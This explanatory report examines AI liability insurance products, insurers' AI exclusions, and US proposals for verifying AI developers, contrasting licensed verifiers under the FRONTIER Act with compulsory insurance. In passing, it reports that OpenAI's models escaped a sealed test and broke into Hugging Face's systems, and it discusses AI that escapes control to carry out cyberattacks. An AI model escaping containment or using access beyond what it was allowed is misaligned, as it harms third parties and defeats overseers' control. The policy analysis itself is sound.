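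Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, sells a version of this cover with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette reports that the policy pays up to €15 million when a system misses an agreed accuracy target. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* adds that the policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies. The maker of the retailer's agent could therefore hold this policy and still be uninsured against a leak. Munich Re suggests that buyers of insured systems can skip lengthy trials, but a buyer who did so would lose a chance to find faults that the accuracy target does not measure.

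Armilla, a managing general agent, launched AI liability insurance in April 2025, and Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer, bear the risk. National Law Review's *Affirmative Artificial Intelligence Insurance Coverages Emerge* lists invented answers, deteriorating performance and departures from expected behaviour among the risks the policy covers. The policy requires continuing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Armilla says in *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) that it combines technical tests with evidence of good management, and that certified companies may get better terms.

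This cover supports a claim that a system still works about as well as it did when Armilla assessed it. It is weaker evidence about harm from a system that works as expected. If Armilla found in its assessment that an agent leaked a record once in 10,000 conversations, further leaks at that rate might not count as a departure from expected behaviour.

Google's arrangement with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re mainly covers losses other than those an AI safety claim is about. Hansen and Shokrai (2025) announced in *Expanding our Risk Protection Program with new insurance partners and AI coverage* that Google Cloud customers could buy cyber insurance that expressly covers their "Google-related AI workloads". According to National Law Review, the cover can include income lost when Google Cloud fails, some injuries and property damage, and trade secrets lost through malfunctioning AI tools.

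The policyholder is Google's customer, not Google. Google's software checks how the customer has set up its cloud systems, and the customer can share the results with the insurers. Beazley lets some customers replace the usual application with a one-page statement. The insurers are therefore judging the customer's security much more than the model's behaviour. A retailer's policy is some evidence that its cloud systems are well protected, but not that a Google model gives safe answers. The AI cover may exclude an agent that runs on another company's model.

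Beazley's statement about its ordinary cyber insurance is narrower still. Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the insurer confirmed it would pay for cyber losses when AI contributed to an attack, subject to the policy's existing terms. If criminals use AI to write a convincing email and steal the retailer's data, their use of AI does not cancel the cover. Because the statement concerns the attacker's tools, it supports no claim about the safety of the retailer's own agent.

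A policy from Cowbell, a cyber insurer, comes closer to covering what the maker claimed. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy pays small businesses when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. It covers both the business's own losses and claims by others. Cowbell asks how the business monitors its AI tools, what they may do and what controls apply. A small retailer that bought this policy would have much better protection against a leak, but Cowbell would have assessed that retailer's use of the agent, so another retailer with looser controls could not rely on its judgement.

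None of these policies is good evidence that a model would refuse to help someone make a biological weapon. Cover for false answers or poor performance doesn't address this risk, because a model that gave an attacker accurate instructions would have answered correctly and performed well.

The start-up Testudo covers injuries that result from interacting with AI outputs. But before its launch it said it would not yet insure AI developers and would not require time-consuming audits, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Its policies would therefore show little about a developer's safeguards against weapons.

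### The exclusions of January 2026

Most American businesses have *general liability* insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage they cause to others. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for AI.

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers when generative AI causes it |
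|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate insurance for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can "create content or responses", which could include almost any program that answers a question. They exclude harm "arising out of" such a system, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) warns of disputes over how far the exclusions reach. If a shop assistant uses a chatbot to draft assembly instructions for a shelf, checks them but misses an error, and the shelf falls on a customer, the insurer could attribute the injury to the chatbot while the shop attributes it to the assistant. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further and excluded claims based on "any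 actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used might be enough to exclude a claim.

The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval lets an insurer use the wording but doesn't mean the regulator found AI dangerous. CSIS notes that state regulators oversee insurers' finances and protect consumers but generally don't direct which risks insurers take.

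An insurer may also get approval for the exclusion and not use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, AI Central reports. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July how many insurers had adopted them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

If a policy does not mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for AI losses it never considered, which the industry calls "silent" cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a finding from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. Such an insurer has money at stake but has made no judgement about AI, so its policy does not endorse anyone's agent. If it later excludes AI losses, its exposure falls, but customers lose no information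 about the agent because the policy never contained any.

The new forms matter more for physical harm than for the retailer's leak. CSIS reports that separate cyber policies still cover privacy breaches involving AI. If the agent instead gave a customer dangerous instructions for installing an appliance, the retailer's general liability policy might no longer apply. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling small businesses cover for this kind of accident in March 2026.

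### Whether refusal is a sign of danger

An insurer's refusal is informative about a particular agent only if the insurer would have accepted a safer one. Suppose 30% of agents are unsafe. One insurer inspects each agent carefully and refuses 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. About 79% of the agents it refuses are unsafe, so a customer should take its refusal seriously. A second insurer can barely tell safe agents from unsafe ones, and refuses 90% of the unsafe ones and 80% of the safe ones. Only about 33% of the agents it refuses are unsafe, barely more than the 30% among all agents. A third insurer excludes all AI, so a customer learns nothing about any one agent from its refusal.

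Insurers normally charge more for a danger they understand, as they do for young drivers, but they do not yet understand AI risk well. A general exclusion may therefore reflect that uncertainty rather than a warning about AI as a whole. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market that CSIS quotes, respondents said insurers often could not tell whether a client was using AI. Past losses are also a poor guide to prices because they vary so widely, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

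Few claims have reached insurers so far. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, who spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in insurers continuing to offer cover. Claims also take time to arrive, and lawsuits over generative AI more than doubled in the latest year of data that CSIS cites. But those lawsuits include copyright disputes, which provide little evidence about whether a system is safe.

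Legal doubt is another reason for insurers to refuse cover. Riedenstein (2025) recounts in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that Mosaic told the Financial Times insurers saw AI as too much of a "black box" to establish who was liable. Yet Mosaic sells the accuracy cover described above, which depends on a measurement instead of a finding of fault. This suggests that insurers will sometimes accept an AI risk once they can define the loss clearly. PYMNTS puts the limits on separate AI policies at between $2 million and $50 million, amounts an insurer can afford to lose on one client. These limits also fit the fear of simultaneous claims.

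Some exclusions have commercial motives. Insurers removed hacking losses from ordinary policies and then sold cyber insurance separately, and Lyons sees the same pattern with AI. Lam argues that exclusions also let an insurer keep a client it might otherwise drop. An insurer might exclude AI from a restaurant's policy just to avoid having to consider the restaurant's chatbot.

The timing of one set of exclusions also counts against treating them as a response to known danger. On 10 July 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is much better evidence of danger than the exclusions are, and that evidence came from the developer.

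A large developer may also have little insurance for reasons unrelated to its safety. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of the copyright settlement that Anthropic is paying from its own funds. CSIS reports that both companies have considered a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. Because the developer would fund the captive, a policy from it would add no outside judgement to the developer's claim. If the captive passes some of the risk to an independent reinsurer, the reinsurer's terms might be informative.

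A customer should ask an insurer that refused to cover an agent whether it inspected the agent, what it found and whether it covers similar agents. If the insurer found a specific fault and covers similar agents without it, the refusal is strong evidence.

### Reading a policy beside a marketing claim

ElevenLabs makes AI voice agents for tasks such as customer support and sales. In February 2026, it announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 certificate (ElevenLabs, 2026). The company wrote that its agents and their actions could now be insured "just like any other employee".

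The trigger seems to fit the retailer's main worry. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, reports that the policy covers data leakage and financial losses from invented answers, and that traditional insurers back it. If the maker of the retailer's agent had the same cover, its insurer would have a reason to care about leaks. AIUC's conflicts of interest would remain, but the claim and the policy would at least concern the same harm.

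The comparison with an employee goes much further. Suppose the retailer also sells food, and consider what its insurance might cover after four kinds of mistake.

| What happens | If an employee did it | If a voice agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one customer's records to another | Cyber insurance may pay | The AIUC-backed policy covers data leakage |
| Invents a discount, and the customer loses money by relying on it | Professional liability insurance may pay | The AIUC-backed policy covers financial loss from invented answers |
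| Says a snack contains no peanuts, and the customer has an allergic reaction | General liability insurance would normally pay | Form CG 40 47 would exclude the injury, and the digest mentions only financial loss and data leakage |
| Sends the shop's money to a thief | Crime insurance may pay if the employee was dishonest | Unclear, because crime policies usually define employees as people |

Who holds the policy also matters. CSIS lists ElevenLabs as an AIUC policyholder, but that policy may not protect a retailer that builds its own agent on the ElevenLabs platform. ElevenLabs says such agents are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", but the retailer would still have to get its own agent certified.

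The announcement doesn't give the coverage limit, the exclusions or the insurer's name. CSIS reports that AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage per client. If ElevenLabs had the full amount and it applied to all three million agents on its platform, that would be less than $17 per agent, which would matter if many of them failed together.

ElevenLabs also cites 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories but doesn't say how many its agents passed. Even if the agents passed every test, they could still fail on rare occasions, as with the retailer's trial conversations. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 ordinary calls would have about a 5% chance of handling 5,835 such calls without a failure. But the tests used hostile prompts, so they may reveal faults that ordinary calls would not.

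A claim that matched the policy would be less impressive but much more useful to the retailer: "If our agent leaks data, or an invented answer costs someone money, a named insurer will pay up to a stated amount, subject to these exclusions." If the retailer also knew what share of the loss the insurer passes to reinsurers, it could work out how much the insurer itself would lose.

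## Who should verify: bodies paid by developers, or insurers required by law

AI developers can mostly still choose whether to hire an outside auditor or buy insurance. American legislators have begun to consider requiring outside verification, or rewarding developers that accept it. Most of their proposals rely on *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify that AI developers meet safety outcomes the government has set. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants insurers to do this work instead, and wants the law to require developers to buy insurance from them.

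### The licensed-verifier model

The idea owes much to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to oversee the companies. Each company would have to buy oversight but could choose its regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, so the government would not have to write technical rules that would soon be out of date.

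Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes participation voluntary. A certified developer would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned this approach into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that a different party should do each of three jobs: building the system, testing it and setting the standard. Fathom now proposes making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and leaving it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

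Hadfield and Freedman, who runs Fathom, argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that governments lack the technical knowledge to oversee AI alone, while companies lack the democratic authority to decide what risks the public should bear. One of their precedents is FINRA, a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under government supervision. The comparison leaves out that a developer with several IVOs to choose from could switch to a more lenient one, while a broker that finds FINRA too strict cannot switch.

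### The law in December 2026

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow, so the terms of the July bill may change.

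California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. In the spring, Connecticut enacted a voluntary pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Virginia ordered a study.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses and pays the verifier | What the developer gains | What the verifier can lose |
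|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Before the House | The developer chooses; the bill names no payer, but presumably the developer pays | Compliance with the law, but no protection from lawsuits | Its licence |
| California SB 813 | Failed | The developer | A shield from liability | Its accreditation |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted | The developer | Help in defending a lawsuit, but not a full shield | Its state approval |
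| Virginia study | Ordered in April 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records and systems. The developer and the government would get the same report at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad result from the government. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model.

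A separate section requires a wider group of developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they are following their own safety plans. It bars financial interests between the two and any payment that depends on the result. An auditor could still lose next year's contract after a harsh report. For IVOs, the bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and funding to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

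OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Germer (2026), writing for accountants in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it still lacks truly independent verification.

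### What an IVO would be endorsing, and what it could lose

Under the July bill, an IVO judges whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore approve a dangerous model because it expected the model to be extremely useful. Such a judgement would be hard to prove false, even after a disaster.

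The bill also makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model that an IVO had approved carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied in its report. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which accompanied the July bill, does not mention this immunity.

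One can reasonably argue for some protection from liability, because an IVO with $50 million in capital might refuse every client if one mistake could cost it $1 billion, just as the validator in the earlier example turned everyone away when its exposure was too large. A cap on damages would address that problem and still leave the IVO with money to lose in court, whereas near-total immunity leaves it with little at stake except its licence and reputation.

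The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, among other things, models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This exception gives the IVO a good reason to report faults, but it may also encourage long lists of minor recommendations, written so that the IVO can say it gave a warning whatever goes wrong. To limit this, the bill requires the IVO to state whether the developer's response to its recommendations is adequate.

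The threat of revocation is a stronger deterrent when an IVO has more clients. Suppose each client is worth the same amount in future profit, and a developer that receives a harsh report always switches to another IVO. An IVO with four clients loses a quarter of its business if it honestly gives one of them a harsh report, and all of it if the government revokes its licence for a false one. If it cares only about money, it will be honest when it thinks a false report carries more than a 25% chance of revocation. Higher fees don't change this threshold, because they raise the value of the client and the value of the licence by the same proportion.

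If only five developers are large enough to need an IVO, and three IVOs divide the work evenly, each has fewer than two clients on average. The chance of revocation then has to exceed 60% for the threat to keep an IVO honest. An IVO with one client would lose all its business whether it lost that client or faced revocation, so the threat of revocation could not make it honest. More competition among IVOs makes this worse by leaving each with fewer clients. The July bill sets no minimum term for an IVO's contract, although the Under Secretary could add one by regulation.

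### Weil's case for insurers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) begins with this conflict of interest. An IVO wants repeat business, so it has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Weil compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before 2008. The agencies' record on complex mortgage securities supports that comparison better than their record on ordinary corporate bonds, but a frontier AI model is surely more like a complex mortgage security. A liability shield adds another problem, because developers gain by doing whatever earns the shield and may neglect other ways to reduce harm.

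To police IVOs by revoking the right licences, government officials would have to recognise bad technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. Supporters of the model propose private verifiers because governments don't understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it directly. Weil argues that if the government could police IVOs reliably, much of the reason to use private verifiers would disappear.

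Supporters often answer that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, yet its mark is trustworthy. Weil replies that buyers of electrical goods are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, so they insist on a mark they can trust. Much of the risk from frontier AI, however, falls on people who neither built nor bought the system, such as the victims of a cyberattack by an AI that has escaped control. The retailer's agent is an intermediate case, because a leak would harm both the retailer that bought it and the retailer's shoppers.

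Weil then argues that an insurer has the incentive an IVO lacks. It pays more in claims if it charges a dangerous developer too little, and it loses the client if it charges too much. Because it remains exposed throughout the policy, it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to require it to fix problems as a condition of continued cover. It could employ the same experts as an IVO or hire an independent evaluator.

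The insurance has to be compulsory because developers have little reason to insure against damages they could not pay anyway. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules, while the insurers would judge the models. Weil points out that the FRONTIER Act already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight, so Congress could adopt this plan by amending the act.

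Insurers would charge more when they were unsure of the risk, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity. Suppose an insurer offers $500 million of cover and thinks the yearly chance of a full loss is between 0.5% and 4%. If it prices for the worst case, it charges $20 million a year for expected claims. A developer that opened its records and persuaded the insurer that the true figure was 1% would save $15 million a year, enough to pay for several serious audits.

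The policies would cover the developer as a whole and last one year, so that they keep up with new models. The insurer would have to reassess the risk in response to a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or the discovery of abilities beyond those already tested. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for IVOs, which must report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

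### The limits Weil sets

Weil restricts the claim to insurable losses. He concedes that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor when it comes to extreme and improbable catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no group of insurers could pay for a disaster of that size.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, is mainly about harm near or beyond the limit of what can be insured. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The insurers Trout consulted might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes. They would have reason to prevent the smallest events that meet the bill's definition, but their incentive would not grow with the size of the disaster.

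Weil therefore adds a duty to disclose. Insurers would have to reveal their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Government overseers would focus on the dangers that premiums don't reflect. Weil also expects covering the insurable risks to help with larger ones, since better protection against model theft and stronger containment reduce both. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to much worse events.

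The disclosure duty might matter more to outsiders than the premium does. A retailer could learn from a published assessment what an insurer had tested and found, which a certificate of insurance does not show. But an insurer that is liable for a false assessment has a reason to write a vague one. Weil compares the duty to insurers' existing obligation to file their prices and policy wording with state regulators. Those filings mostly describe how an insurer treats a class of customers, and many states exempt the specialist insurers that take on unusual risks. Legislators would need to specify which tests and results an insurer had to publish for each developer.

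### Whether insurers would do better

A developer would choose and pay its insurer too, so it could still shop around for the lowest price. Insurers that wanted its business might cut their premiums or ask fewer questions, as cyber insurers have done. But an insurer that charges too little or asks too few questions loses money when claims come in, without anyone having to prove that its assessment was careless. This deterrent is weaker for rare losses, because an insurer can undercharge for decades before one happens.

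The law would also have to say what the insurance must cover. If insurers could exclude biological weapons or cyberattacks, a developer could meet the requirement with a policy that left out the most serious safety claims. But if the law banned such exclusions, some insurers might refuse to sell the cover. Weil says the system is working if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium. That is fair when the premium is high because the insurer has found a danger. But if insurers refuse everyone because they can't assess the risk, the insurance requirement bans frontier AI without legislators having decided to ban it.

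Legislators might instead set the minimum too low to matter. Car insurance, one of Weil's models, is compulsory in nearly every American state, but many states require only about $25,000 of cover for one person's injuries. A claim of that size would be negligible to a large AI developer. If the minimum were very high, several insurers would probably share the policy, and each, as with directors' insurance, would gain only a fraction of the benefit from a thorough inspection. To address this, the law could make one insurer responsible for commissioning an assessment on behalf of the rest.

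A government that relies on insurers must still make some technical judgements. To check that an insurer is solvent, officials must estimate how much it could owe and how likely several developers are to fail at the same time. Frontier AI lacks the decades of claims data available for car accidents, so officials would have to ask experts, some of whom would probably work for the companies seeking cover. Still, deciding how much capital an insurer needs is easier than deciding whether each model is safe, and regulators can demand a wide margin for error.

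Insurers and IVOs would both find it difficult to test AI systems well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An insurer could pay for better tests, but it can't guarantee that anyone knows how to design them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law, so they can change their methods as they learn. Insurers could also adapt their methods in this way.

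The most basic requirement is liability. Weil and Arnold warned in 2025 that insurance probably would not work without it, and IVO supporters agree. Hadfield and Freedman write that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability standards, which only governments can set. They also describe an Ohio bill under which a developer that submitted to verification would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

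Combining that kind of protection with compulsory insurance would weaken the insurer's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and victims would win in 60% of cases. The insurer expects to pay $6 million a year. If a certificate makes lawsuits harder and victims win only 20% of the time, the insurer expects to pay $2 million. Its financial incentive to reduce the danger falls by two-thirds, even though the danger is the same. For this reason, Weil's plan gives developers no immunity. The FRONTIER Act doesn't shield them either, and according to the sponsors' summary it preserves generally applicable laws, which should include most negligence law.

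### Ronen's plan for insurers to hire auditors

After Enron collapsed, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed a similar change for company accounts. In *Post-Enron Reform* (2002), he suggested that companies buy *financial statement insurance*, which would compensate investors for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer would appoint and pay the auditor.

An insurer would first examine the company and offer it a maximum amount of cover at a stated premium. Shareholders would vote on how much to buy, and the company would publish the terms. The auditor would then check the accounts on the insurer's behalf. If the auditor was satisfied, the cover would take effect on those terms. If the auditor found serious problems, the insurer could change the terms or refuse cover.

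Publishing each company's cover and premium is an important part of the plan. If one company paid $2 million for $500 million of cover and a similar company paid $10 million for the same cover, investors could see the difference, and the second company's managers would have a reason to improve their accounts. Customers of AI developers can seldom compare developers this way, because premiums are usually private.

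The plan would leave some conflicts of interest. The insurer would want a strict auditor before providing cover, but if investors later claimed that the accounts were false, the insurer would save money by arguing that they were accurate. Like any insurer, it would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit.

No country or stock exchange appears to have adopted the scheme, so its effects on audits are unknown. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked this way. Congress had made a smaller change in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor.

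Ronen's plan may have failed to spread because no company had much reason to go first. A company with good accounts already had a clean audit opinion that investors accepted, and one with bad accounts would not have wanted the scrutiny. Weil's version would solve that problem by being compulsory, but legislators would then be requiring an arrangement whose closest model in auditing has never been tried.

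### Other ways to choose and pay a verifier

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues discuss how to pay auditors. They recommend no single payment model, but their two highest assurance levels rule out payment by the audited company. Several designs lie between an IVO that the developer hires and an insurer that does the verifying itself.

| Design | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays it | What it risks by being lenient | Main weakness |
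|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator, by lot | The developer or a fund, at a fixed rate | Future assignments | Few qualified verifiers |
| Pooled fees | The fund or the developer | All developers together | Future money from the fund | Developers may influence the fund |
| Evaluator hired by an insurer | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer's business | Little concern for harm above the policy limit |
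| Bonded or liable verifier | The developer | The developer | Its bond, or damages | Someone must decide when it was wrong |

Random assignment has the best evidence, because it was part of the package of changes that sharply reduced false reports in the Gujarat experiment. For frontier AI, a regulator could assign each developer a randomly chosen IVO for three years, so that the developer could not dismiss it for a harsh report. Excluding IVOs with recent ties to the developer could leave very few to choose from.

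Fathom reports that Anthropic has called for pooled funding of evaluators and for safeguards against shopping for lenient ones. Pooling money does little by itself. If five developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund that pays whichever evaluator each developer selects, a lenient evaluator still wins more work. To prevent this, the fund would have to choose the evaluators, and people independent of the developers would have to run it. Fathom criticises OpenAI's plan for letting developers hire their own auditors, but developers would also hire their own IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom welcomed. The bill's licensing and conflict-of-interest rules make that arrangement safer, but developers would still choose who verifies them.

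An evaluator hired by an insurer would answer to a company that loses money when the evaluator misses a fault. This incentive would probably work best for harms well within the policy limit, as with the auditors in Ronen's plan. The evaluator's reports would also belong to the insurer unless the law required publication.

A bond could give an IVO something to lose besides its licence, but how large it must be depends on what triggers payment. Suppose an IVO earns $2 million a year in profit from an unsafe developer that has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and the IVO forfeits its bond only if investigators trace the catastrophe to its report. If they would trace half of such catastrophes, a purely self-interested IVO would refuse to approve the developer only if the bond exceeded $400 million, which few IVOs could raise.

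Now suppose the IVO forfeits the bond when a second team finds a serious error in its work. If the regulator orders a re-check in 20% of cases, and the second team finds the error half the time, a bond of just over $20 million is enough. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, though it does not require a different IVO to do them. Because the IVO would lose this bond for a bad assessment and not for a catastrophe, Congress could add it without repealing the immunity from lawsuits.

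Congress could also combine the two main proposals by requiring $500 million of insurance and letting the lead insurer select the developer's IVO. The IVO would still report to the government every six months on dangers of every size. The insurer would have a reason to choose a demanding IVO, at least for harms it might have to pay for. But the IVO would depend on the insurer for its next contract, and an insurer with a $500 million limit has no financial reason to pay for tests that matter only for larger disasters.
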